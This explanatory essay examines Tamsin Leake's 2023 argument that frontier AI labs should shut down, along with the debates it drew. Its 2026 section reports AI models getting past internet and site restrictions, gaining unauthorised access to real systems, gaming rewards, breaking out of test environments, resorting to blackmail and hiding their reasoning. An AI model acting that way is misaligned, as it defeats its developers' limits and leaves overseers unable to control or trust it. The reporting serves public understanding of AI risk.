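# Tamsin Leake's 2023 call for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to shut down

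## What the post asks for and how its argument runs

"OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down" is a short essay by Tamsin Leake, a researcher in AI alignment, which is the attempt to make AI systems pursue outcomes that are good for people. Leake posted it in December 2023 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites whose users often debate catastrophic risks from AI. The three companies it names were then the best-known frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, DeepMind belongs to Google, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Leake argued that all three were on course to build a system that would kill everyone, that nobody knew how to prevent this, and that they should therefore shut down voluntarily.

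Leake opens almost apologetically, saying that many readers will find the point obvious but that important things are worth saying anyway. The post drew a modest response. GreaterWrong (2023), a site that mirrors both forums, lists the Effective Altruism Forum version under 17 December, with 22 points from readers' votes and 22 comments. Another user's question about the most representative argument for existential risk from AI, posted on the same forum two days earlier, had 117 points.

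### Leake and Orthogonal

In a short biography, Leake lists the job of co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, and the field of agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Orthogonal is a small non-profit in Europe. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023), which Leake published in May 2023 under the username carado, sets out its two-part plan. The researchers would write down, entirely in mathematics, a goal that leads to good outcomes when a machine pursues it. They would then design an AI that takes such a goal as its input and acts on it. Leake insists on mathematics because a formal definition would keep its meaning as an AI learns and reorganises its concepts, while an instruction in English might come to mean something else to a much more capable system.

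The leading candidate for such a goal is QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval. Leake has explained it in comments roughly as follows. At a known moment, a thoughtful person receives a block of about a gigabyte of random data. The AI has to estimate what that person would have written in reply if the block had held a question instead. A reply can start another round with a new question, and so on, which gives the imagined person as much time as they need to decide what the AI should do. The process ends with a utility function, a rule that scores possible actions. Since the AI can never be sure what the person would have answered, it weighs each hypothesis M about the person by its probability P(M) and picks the action A with the highest value of Σ P(M) · U(M, A), where U(M, A) is the score of A if M is true.

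Leake accepts that nobody could compute this directly, so most of the work still lay ahead. The imagined person inside QACI has unlimited time, but the researchers do not, because, in the words of the same comment, "eventually OpenAI or someone else kills everyone". Leake argues that ordinary progress at the labs can produce a system that strongly pursues a goal nobody picked, which sets a deadline for alignment research. Each advance in capabilities work (research and engineering that makes AI systems more able, as opposed to safer) brings that deadline closer without shortening Orthogonal's task. *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) adds that an aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability that has good goals, is harder to build than just any superintelligence, and that many more people and resources go into the easier task. When announcing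 Orthogonal, Leake had said that if other organisations "buy time" by restraining their systems, Orthogonal meant to do the research that the time was for.

Leake thinks that most attempts to control the inner workings of current models are misguided, and harmful once published, and so gives the labs little credit for their own safety work. Leake did not expect Orthogonal to succeed either. The May plan puts the share of possible futures it might save below half, and perhaps below a tenth. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the announcement, *Orthogonal*, regretted how little discussion the programme had drawn. Leake believes that closing the labs would gain time, but a reader who expects the useful alignment research to come from inside them will not see it that way.

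### Calls to stop in 2023

Leake joined an argument that had been public for nine months. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter urging AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months, as Sara Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about AI risk and whose view of it Leake largely shares, declined to sign. In TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month moratorium was better than none but did not go far enough, and called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under this proposal, governments would cap the computing power anyone may use for training, track every AI chip sold, and be willing to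 destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies kept building AI. By the time Leake's essay appeared, Altman had also just lost his job and regained it within days during OpenAI's board crisis that November.

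### The demand

Leake's central demand is that "OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, and other AI organizations focused on capabilities, should shut down." Leake says a lab that will not close should at least stop all capabilities work and do only alignment. The demand extends to smaller developers, because Leake argues that they would not exist unless their staff believed they had a real chance of advancing towards more powerful AI. It also covers suppliers such as EleutherAI, which trains and releases open models, and Hugging Face, which hosts models and tools for download. For suppliers, Leake's test is whether their work, on net, raises the chance that everyone dies. Leake wants people who work at any of these places to quit, or else slow the organisation down from within.

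Leake sets no date for reopening, names no authority to enforce the closure and does not make the closure depend on any test. The proposal differs in these ways from several others that are easily confused with it.

The signatories of the March letter asked for a six-month pause, after which training could in principle resume. An enforced stop of the kind Yudkowsky described would bind every company and country, willing or not, and a government could impose it on a lab that completely disagreed with Leake's essay. Under a conditional commitment, a lab keeps working and promises to hold back if its tests show a given level of danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example, and GreaterWrong (2023) lists a LessWrong post about it on 18 December, the day after Leake's essay. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a later post that makes a similar demand of any one lab, raises three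 questions about such promises: what the conditions are, how anyone will know they have been met, and whether the lab will then keep its word.

Leake wants each lab to shut down immediately, indefinitely and voluntarily, whatever its rivals do. This requires no treaty and no agreement on how to measure danger, but it binds only those it persuades, and the people it must persuade have the most money and status at stake. Leake therefore has to give each lab, and ultimately each employee, a reason to stop even if no others do.

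### Definitions and premises

Leake calls the dangerous technology powerful AI, or PAI. The term covers systems that can steer the world towards their goals so forcefully that nobody can stop them, and systems that can kill everyone without having goals of their own. Leake's example of the second kind is a system that generates a supervirus when someone plugs it into a protein printer. PAI differs somewhat from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. A narrow tool for designing viruses could be PAI without being AGI, while an AGI too weak to overpower anyone would not be PAI.

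Leake also uses "aligned" more narrowly than most writing on AI does. For Leake, a system is aligned if, once it has the power to steer the world unstoppably, it wants "nice things" and has no goals that entail killing everyone. Leake adds in passing that such deadly goals are the default. Behaving well today doesn't make a chatbot aligned, since the definition concerns what a system would want with far more power. The definition also doesn't fit the supervirus machine, which wants nothing; its safety depends on who may use it and what they connect it to. AI could also take permanent control of the future while people stay alive, an outcome usually called disempowerment. This falls between the two outcomes Leake describes, but the essay is about extinction throughout.

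With these terms in place, the argument has four stated premises and one that Leake leaves unstated:

1. Nobody knows how to build PAI that does not kill everyone.
2. The labs will reach PAI before they solve alignment.
3. A rival's building PAI is no reason to build it first.
4. People inside the labs gain nothing by continuing.
5. (Unstated) Closing these labs would lower the total risk.

The ignorance described in premise 1 doesn't justify closure by itself, because a lab could reply that its alignment team exists to find the answers. Premise 2 rules out that reply, and Leake gives it more space than any other premise. Leake allows that OpenAI's alignment plan might work if the company had enough care and enough time, but thinks it has neither. The standard Leake uses is a passage from Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which describes a project whose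 technical lead has already devised deep new alignment methods and has almost unlimited authority inside the organisation. Everyone there expects the problem to be terribly hard, and the team aims for the most limited AGI that could keep the next project from destroying the world. Leake thinks no major lab remotely resembles this project.

Leake also faults OpenAI for making the race a public event, and gives Anthropic some credit for not having tried to. In a separate comment, Leake argues that turning the GPT models into a product was worse than building them, because the resulting excitement left alignment researchers with less time. Leake does not judge the companies less harshly for having safety teams, because those teams have not stopped capabilities work. Leake regards stopping it as the one step that matters, and sees no reason to think that the teams will get to take the second-best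 or third-best step either.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the labs will build something that kills everyone if they carry on. A weaker claim, that there is a serious chance they will do so, could still support stopping. Leake states both premises without qualification, which commenters objected to.

A lab that accepted both premises might still refuse to close alone if it thought somebody worse would build PAI first. Premise 3 addresses this case. Leake uses the example of China, reasoning that a country cannot protect itself from a machine that kills everyone by building the machine sooner. This depends heavily on premise 1, because it assumes that PAI is equally deadly whoever builds it. If one developer had a one-in-five chance of getting alignment right and its rival had a one-in-fifty chance, the first developer would have some reason to build it before the rival did.

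Leake had written on the same theme earlier in the month. "We're all in this together", whose title the shutdown essay repeats as a phrase, is dated 5 December on GreaterWrong (2023), with 69 points and 65 comments. It opens, on carado's LessWrong page, by rejecting the idea that power, economics and politics settle what the future contains. Leake writes that almost all of the future's contents depend on which of two engineering problems people solve. If that is right, the labs and their rivals have far more in common than a race suggests.

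Premises 1 to 3 could show that closing the labs is good for humanity. That might be enough for a legislator, but Leake is asking people to give up jobs and fortunes voluntarily. Premise 4 is therefore that they would give up very little, since extra wealth is useless both to the dead and in the utopia that Leake expects if alignment succeeds. In another comment, Leake writes that the public wrongly assumes the frontier labs serve their own interests, when they are acting against everyone's, including their own. Leake guesses that this happens because people who already work in AI find it easy to tell themselves that the work is safe, or to enjoy the money and not think about it.

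This appeal to self-interest works only if leaving a lab lowers the probability that everyone dies. Suppose that leaving costs someone an amount w and lowers that probability by d, and that the person values survival at V, measured in the same units as w. Leaving is the better choice when d × V is greater than w. If V is enormous, a tiny d is enough, and Leake says that even a small reduction in the risk is worth having. But if someone else takes over the work at once, d may be zero, and staying for the salary is then the better choice.

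So premise 4 and the conclusion both depend on premise 5. Even if the first four premises are true, the labs could close, other companies could build the same systems a little later, and everyone could die anyway. Commenters in the thread raised this replacement objection. Leake does not argue for premise 5 in the essay, but remarks elsewhere suggest the reasoning behind it. When a user compared the spread of AI capabilities to a dam that must burst, Leake agreed but replied that people can delay it. In a different exchange, Leake hoped that convincing only the current heads of the major labs might gain most of the time that could be gained, because so little was left.

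Lowering the risk therefore means delaying PAI so that more alignment research is finished before it arrives. Closing the labs achieves this only if it delays PAI long enough to matter and somebody uses the delay well. But closure would scatter the alignment researchers the labs employ. Leake's weaker demand, that the labs stay open and do only alignment, avoids this problem, so premise 5 is easier to defend for a lab that converts than for one that closes.

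## Can the labs make powerful AI safe?

Leake's first two premises are that nobody knows how to build PAI that leaves people alive, and that the labs will build PAI before anyone finds out how. The essay gives little evidence for either, and commenters criticized how confidently she stated both. The labs' disclosures since then support the second premise better than the first.

### Yudkowsky's standard

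Leake judges the labs by a standard from Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, an informal answer to an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would need. Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017 but did not post it on LessWrong until May 2022. It describes several grades of performance on each of six dimensions, starting with token efforts. Leake's argument concerns the "adequate" grade.

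| Dimension | What an adequate project has |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may prepare to erase the disks in case it ever tries to release the AI openly. |
| Research closure | All staff agree to keep results secret, and people see only what they need for their work. |
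| Operational security | Major governments cannot quietly steal the code without an unusual effort. The AGI runs on guarded machines with no outside connection. |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff put avoiding harm to humanity first, and have an explicit long-run goal of acting on what people would want on fuller reflection. |
| Alignment mindset | A technical lead with a record of deep new alignment methods has almost unlimited authority. Staff write down the assumptions behind the alignment plan and keep checking them. |
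| Resources | The project is about two years ahead of everyone else. |

Leake quotes only the entry on alignment mindset. The demands for secrecy and a long lead come from Yudkowsky's forecast that the first AGI project will spend at least a year with a system it cannot yet align well enough to prevent others from destroying the world. He expects that anyone who obtained the code during that time could remove its safeguards and destroy the world immediately.

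Leake is clearly right that the labs fall short. Even on resources, no American lab has close to the required lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart. Alignment mindset is harder to judge from outside. Yudkowsky admits to having no instructions that would help just any organisation improve at it, and wrote in 2017 that success essentially required trusting either Yudkowsky or a colleague, Nate Soares.

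But the labs' failure to meet this standard matters only if a project really has to meet it. Yudkowsky set the bar so high because he already believed that alignment is extremely difficult and that a single mistake could be fatal. Someone who thinks alignment is moderately hard can agree that every lab fails the test and keep working at one. Yudkowsky was also less categorical than Leake, at least in 2017. He guessed then that DeepMind might be able to save the world if it set up a secret, secure and well-led group with the right mindset.

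Leake's argument about safety teams has a different gap. A team that thought the models of 2023 were harmless had no reason to stop anything, however much power it had. Smaller safety measures also hurt a company less than a halt would, so a team might well persuade the company to adopt them but fail to persuade it to stop.

### The dispute over certainty

The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum began when a commenter suggested that Leake should at least have linked to arguments for two claims: that AI systems will by default have goals that entail killing everyone, and that OpenAI's alignment plan will not work. Another commenter, who works on AI safety full-time, strongly downvoted the post for treating these claims as established fact. This commenter thought that many people in the field believe both with more confidence than anyone's arguments can justify.

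A defender of the post replied that others had already written plenty on the subject and that there was a decent level of consensus. The safety researcher knew the essays, denied that there was a consensus, and did not find the arguments rigorous enough. The defender answered that nobody had debunked the risk nearly as rigorously, and that a $1,000 bounty on the question was still open. The defender also quoted Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who finds the arguments for existential risk less detailed than he would like and the counterarguments much worse. The researcher pointed out that Ngo is fairly cautious and agreed with him that the risk is real, but objected to people who are absolutely sure.

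Part of the exchange was about what "default" means. Defenders explained that an AI would have some arbitrary goal and people would die as a side effect of its pursuing that goal; nobody expects it to start out wanting to kill them. Since more matter and energy help with almost any goal, they said, it might turn the planet into computing hardware or dismantle the Sun. The researcher twice corrected the wording of the original comment but maintained the objection, with good reason, because the side-effect argument explains how an arbitrary goal could kill everyone but doesn't show that training produces arbitrary goals.

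When another user asked for examples of informed disagreement, the researcher listed several lines of work. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, which may help a human judge settle questions too hard to answer unaided. Process supervision, which Stuhlmüller and Byun had defended, judges a model on each step of its work as well as the result, so training is less likely to reward methods people cannot follow. Shard theory, developed mostly by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, is the idea that training gives a network many motives that become active in different situations. Such a system would not single-mindedly maximise one goal, whereas many older arguments for catastrophe assume that an AI would.

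The researcher also cited Matthew Barnett, who argued that developers had specified human values far more successfully than Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had expected. The researcher's claim was that developers had got GPT models to act on those values. Pessimists often took it to mean only that the models understand what people value, and they had always thought an AI could understand human values without caring about them.

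The defender replied that none of this was watertight or would work for a superintelligence, and that GPT-4 was safe only because it was weak. The defender argued that if an AI were 99.999999% aligned but took billions of actions a minute, everyone would still be dead after a little while. At one billion actions a minute, that failure rate gives ten failures a minute, but how long people would survive depends on the share of failures that would kill everyone, which the defender did not estimate. If that share is one in a million, the average wait for a fatal failure is about ten weeks; if it is one in a trillion, the wait is about 190,000 years. The defender also treated misalignment as random failures, while Leake fears a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal and would look for the fatal action.

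The critics were right that Leake states contested claims as facts. Even the essay's defender put the chance of doom at 50% or more and said that nobody puts it at 100%. But "nobody knows how to make this safe" is a weaker claim than "this will kill everyone", and the researcher's list does little to rebut it. Debate and process supervision were promising research directions in 2023, but nobody knew that either would work on a system more capable than its overseers. A case for stopping doesn't depend on the stronger claim, which Leake needs only to conclude that continuing means certain death.

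### Extinction or loss of control

A LessWrong commenter agreed with Leake's conclusion but expected humanity to lose control of its future rather than die out. The commenter put the chance of disempowerment at 90% and of extinction at 30% if AGI arrived within a few years through scaled-up language models. The 90% appears to include the 30%, which would leave a 60% chance that people survive without control of their future. The commenter thought that a civilisation of AGIs might well decide, on reflection, to spare humanity, and attributed most of the extinction risk to misuse and to rogue AGIs that would later regret what they had done.

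The commenter thought the case for shutdown would still hold if "extinction" were replaced with "extinction or disempowerment", because permanent loss of control is already very bad. This seems right for premises 1 and 2, and the change even strengthens them, since an AI can take control without having goals that require people's deaths. But it weakens premises 3 and 4. Money could still be worth something to people living under AI rule, so a lab employee gives up more by leaving. It also matters who builds powerful AI first if some developers are more likely than others to build AIs that spare people. The commenter acknowledged this, and regretted that it gives the labs another argument for competing.

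### Safety research inside the labs

Closing a lab would also end its safety research. One LessWrong commenter thought this might make closure harmful overall, because companies such as Anthropic, which sell products and invest heavily in safety, seemed the best place to do that research at the time. The commenter's first reason was that companies had more money. OpenAI and DeepMind were each spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on staff and compute, and OpenAI had about $1 billion in revenue, while most non-profits in the field, such as Redwood Research, had only a handful of people. Governments could fund the research instead, as the US government does for 40% of the country's basic research, but the commenter expected academics to relabel their existing projects as AI safety and waste much of the money.

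High salaries also attract talented people, and the labs can put dozens of them on one project. Compute matters because some experiments require very large models. DeepMind had fine-tuned a model with 540 billion parameters to study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, while outside researchers usually had to use models of around 7 billion. On quality, the commenter cited Anthropic's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its constitutional AI method, which trains a model to correct its own answers against a list of written principles.

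The commenter made an exception for theoretical work such as agent foundations, where the labs have less of an advantage. Since that is Leake's field, their disagreement was largely about which research is useful. A lab that met only Leake's weaker demand would keep its researchers and computers together, at least until the money from existing products ran out.

Others doubted that safety research does any good inside the labs. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic cannot keep up as their colleagues make models larger and connect them to more of the world. Their findings also help the companies build more useful products and can give other researchers ideas for new capabilities. Competition may lead managers to move safety staff to other work, and a visible safety team helps a lab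 recruit idealists and lobby politicians. Remmelt also wanted 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, to stop recommending jobs at these companies without a warning.

80,000 Hours replied that it did not think safety research at the labs was harmful overall, and that for some readers a job there, even outside safety, could be the best career step. Its published advice was more cautious, urging readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. A commenter on Remmelt's post said that anyone who turns down such a job leaves it to somebody less worried about safety, and that staff who argue persuasively about the danger can change what a company believes.

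Both sides could be right about different projects. Work that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably is also product development, as Remmelt says. Investigating why a lab's models misbehave is harder for outsiders to do, because they rarely have access to the training data and the unreleased models.

### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic has published more than its rivals about its models' failures, so most of the detailed evidence concerns Claude. The company's earlier assessments were reassuring. In October 2025, its researchers Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reported a very low, though not fully negligible, risk that its deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals" as a finding.

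In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in an outside tester's setup had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to motivated reasoning, since the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. When researchers later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the test was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow, saying that the models kept trying to solve the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what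 they had done.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less severe than in the earlier incidents, but it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

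None of this resembles an AI that wants to take over the world, but it offers little comfort to the optimists of 2023, because a model that dodges restrictions to finish a task is not reliably doing what its developers meant. An experiment at Anthropic suggests how the problem could grow. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks where cheating could earn the reward. In simulations, this model tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

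This is fairly good evidence that ordinary training can produce a strong drive that nobody chose, as Leake feared. It also shows that developers can reduce the problem by finding and removing the faulty tasks. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on test scenarios in which earlier models resorted to blackmail. An outside group could hardly have run the experiment, because it required tasks from a frontier lab's own training runs. The experiment therefore also supports the commenter who valued research inside the labs.

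Whether such repairs will keep working is less clear. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described internal models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many current methods would then fail. The defender on the Effective Altruism Forum had made much the same objection three years earlier. The accounts are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the models, but the sources have reasons to play the problem down.

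The evidence for premise 2 is stronger, because the labs have admitted some of it themselves. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its thinking. Mills reports that Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, warned in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe".

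Amodei (2026) is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Leake's critics had made the same complaint about Leake's pessimism. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

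### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted some capabilities work for safety reasons. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service.

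Anthropic had interrupted its work several times by then. In February it threw away three days of training after a model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. After the July incidents, it suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve security and alignment.

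These events count against Leake's doubt that even lesser safety steps would follow, since the labs have now taken several, somewhat to their own disadvantage. The November delay is the best counterexample, because Anthropic was not reacting to an emergency. How much time a delay by one lab gains is a separate question.

Leake mainly argued that safety teams lack the power to shut capabilities work down, and the pauses do little to refute this. OpenAI resumed after less than two weeks, and Anthropic restarted most of its suspended training once it had better monitoring. Because Amodei runs Anthropic, the November delay is evidence of what a chief executive will do voluntarily, but it is weak evidence of whether a safety team could overrule one. Lifland quotes Amodei as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while promising that Anthropic would stop if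 it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI already think that training should stop, and employees told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

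## If these labs closed, would others take their place?

One objection is that other companies would build the same systems if these labs closed. Leake answers it only in the case of China, so most of the debate about it took place in the comments.

Lab leaders make a similar objection. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. If they are right, a lab that closed would mainly give up its place to another.

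### A field led by believers

The longest LessWrong exchange about the call began with a commenter who agreed with Leake and thought the objection that others would replace the labs was much weaker than it seems. The commenter argued that believers led the three labs, many of whose founders had taken the danger of AGI seriously from the start and set up their companies as a convoluted plan to prevent extinction. By the commenter's account, they did so when AI researchers treated AGI as almost taboo and investors saw little money in it.

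According to this commenter, believers in AGI were still leading the field in December 2023, and no other major organisation had a solid plan for reaching it. If the three labs closed, there might be nobody to take up the idea. Companies would keep making language models larger, which the commenter considered mostly safe, and would move towards AGI without much direction, perhaps taking a few decades longer. The commenter called this a strong view, weakly held.

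One opponent named Meta and Inflection AI as other large developers, and expected many employees of the closed labs to found new ones. This opponent was unimpressed by both companies. Inflection had promised models 10 and then 100 times larger than GPT-4 but seemed to have no idea beyond making models larger, and Meta had not matched GPT-4 despite all its resources. Some of the labs' employees were good researchers who could not run a company. Those who could would probably scatter across several start-ups, which would advance more slowly than the original labs.

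A user called O O replied that the break-up of Standard Oil had led to innovations in drilling, and that far worse companies had raised billions of dollars. The commenter answered that better drilling presumably paid off immediately, while steps towards AGI might not, and that many newly unemployed researchers would compete for the same investors. O O pointed out that Uber took more than ten years to become profitable, and that several venture capitalists already believed in AGI.

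Another opponent said that the commenter was relying on a myth of the lone innovator. Alexander Graham Bell was merely the first to reach the patent office with the telephone, and the opponent had found other people close behind every invention they had researched. AI seemed an especially clear case because it depended on computing power, and it had advanced about as early as hardware and budgets of around $1 billion per model allowed. There were also plenty of believers outside the leading labs, such as the people behind EleutherAI, who had replicated large models on their own.

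The commenter preferred to compare AGI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Such a project needs talented people, billions of dollars and leaders with a clear aim, all in one place. If nobody elsewhere has realised that its goal is possible, stopping the project could delay the result for a long time. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb only four years after the United States, which weakens the commenter's argument. The telephone is also a poor guide, because the existence of a rival inventor with a similar device does not show how long it takes to replace an organisation that spends billions.

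The two sides had moved closer by the end. The commenter accepted that people without any special vision would eventually reach AGI as compute grew and they tried more designs, but argued that the group with the best combination of understanding and compute would get there first, so breaking up the best teams would still delay AGI. The opponent continued to doubt that the delay could last decades. Someone else remarked that people who want to start an AI company are not waiting for the big labs to close, so closure would surely help a lot even if it did not solve the problem.

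Commenters on *A frontier AI company should shut down* expected a closed lab's customers to move to a competitor that might be less safe, and new companies to fill any gap in the market. One thought the US government would demand the lab's models, chips and research on national security grounds and pass them to a government programme or a well-connected company. Another gave about a 50% chance that this would not happen, and doubted that the government could assemble a team as good as the ones at the labs.

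The staff may matter more than the equipment. Miller, a LessWrong user who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50%, argues that an individual employee who quits will most likely be replaced by someone almost as good. This argument is less convincing if all of a company's researchers refuse to do capabilities work. A commenter on the later shutdown post thought that such a refusal at Anthropic would slow the field meaningfully, because so few people really understand what is going on. But if a chief executive who agrees with Leake closes a company whose staff do not, most of them can carry on elsewhere.

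One LessWrong commenter answered the objection with Jesus's saying that temptation will come into the world anyway, but you should not be the person who brings it. This is a reason for an employee to leave even if leaving changes nothing, but it does not support premise 5, that closing the labs would lower the total risk.

### "But China!"

Leake argues that building a deadly machine before China does protects nobody. Samin later made the same argument on LessWrong about two American companies, asking what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone slightly earlier than OpenAI would have.

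A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Leake had left out AI that is dangerous without being fatal, such as a superintelligent oracle that only answers questions. People could survive such a system and still be much worse off if a hostile government had it first. The commenter also thought that closing the labs would weaken a country's bargaining position, because international agreements are easier to reach when neither side has to give up a competitive advantage. The commenter admitted to knowing nothing about negotiations between great powers, but the point is reasonable, because a country that has already stopped cannot offer to stop in exchange for concessions. The United States could still bargain with its control over chip exports, however.

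Leake's essay of 5 December had drawn a similar debate. One commenter argued that the Chinese government does not want to die any more than the American one does, and would accept evidence of the danger as it would evidence of an approaching asteroid. Another replied that there is no such evidence yet. As long as it remains plausible that people can control a superintelligence, each government has to assume that its rival will have one and use it.

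This second commenter made a table of outcomes under different assumptions. In it, if AI is easy to contain, a government that bans it while others race ahead is deposed. If nobody can contain it, the AI decides what happens, regardless of who built it. Leake's reply to the China argument is correct in the second case but not the first, so a government that does not know which case it is in has some reason to keep developing AI.

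Racing has problems even if AI is controllable. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks supporters of racing what they would do after winning. A country that reached AGI a year or two before China would gain very little if it then stood by while China caught up. The China argument is therefore incomplete without a plan for using the lead, and the most obvious plans involve an agreement with China or an attempt to stop its programme by force.

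Leake has also argued that racing is a mistake even for people who care only about their own idea of a good future. In one example, Alice runs a lab called ArmaggAI and Bob runs BigModelsAI, and each hopes to build a superintelligence that will fill the universe with what they value. Alice would like to slow down, but fears that Bob will win if she does. Leake proposes that each resolve that, if they win, they will tell the AI to pursue a mixture of both people's values. The loser's share would depend on how likely the loser was to build an aligned AI, and on how likely both were to follow this procedure. Neither could cheat by pretending to have made this resolution, because a superintelligence could work out what the loser would really have done. Each would then benefit if the other won, and both would lose if everyone died, so both should slow down.

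Leake concedes that this argument gives Alice no reason to slow down if she is certain that her AI will be aligned however fast she builds it. Commenters added that Alice might prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to any compromise with an enemy, and that she will still race if she expects Bob not to cooperate. The argument is also a better case for slowing down than for closing, because a lab that has shut can no longer win and so has no share of the future to offer its rival.

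### How much delay is enough

The disagreement over successors is about how long they would take to replace the labs and how much more dangerous they would be. Suppose closing the labs delays PAI by T years, each year of delay lowers the risk by r percentage points because alignment research advances, and less careful successors raise it by e points. Closure then lowers the total risk if T × r is greater than e.

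The following numbers are purely illustrative. They assume that each year of delay removes 2 points and that the successors add 10.

| Delay | Risk removed | Risk added | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 points | 10 points | 4 points higher |
| 5 years | 10 points | 10 points | No change |
| 20 years | 40 points | 10 points | 30 points lower |

If the risk started at 60%, a three-year delay would raise it to 64%, while a 20-year delay would reduce it to 30%. So the commenter who expected decades of delay and the opponents who expected much less could disagree about whether the labs should close even if they agreed about everything else.

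The value of each year of delay, r, is just as uncertain. Closure would end the labs' safety research, and someone who thinks this research is the most useful might put r at half a point. Even 20 years of delay would then only break even. Someone who shares Leake's preference for mathematical work done outside the labs would set r much higher.

Leake's first premise makes most of this calculation unnecessary. If PAI is certain to kill everyone no matter who builds it, careless successors cannot raise the risk, so the added risk e is zero. Any delay is then a gain if it gives alignment research even a small chance of succeeding, and if it gives none, people still live a few years longer. Leake can therefore recommend closure without estimating how quickly other companies would take over.

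The conclusion changes quickly if the premise is weaker. At the 50% risk that Leake's defender on the Effective Altruism Forum gave as a minimum, careless successors could in principle add another 50 points, so it matters who they are. A halt that binds everyone avoids this problem. To support a halt by only these three labs, one has to believe either that the delay would be long or that the labs that continued would be about as dangerous.

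Some people worry that a delay would partly cancel itself out, because chips would pile up while the leading labs were closed and whoever resumed the work could use them to catch up quickly. This is known as compute overhang. Another LessWrong user, yams, thinks this argument has become nearly indefensible, because progress in AI has greatly accelerated chip manufacturing. With less progress, there would be fewer new chips to pile up. This is persuasive for a general slowdown but less so if only a few labs close, because their rivals would keep ordering chips and could take over the closed labs' unused data centres.

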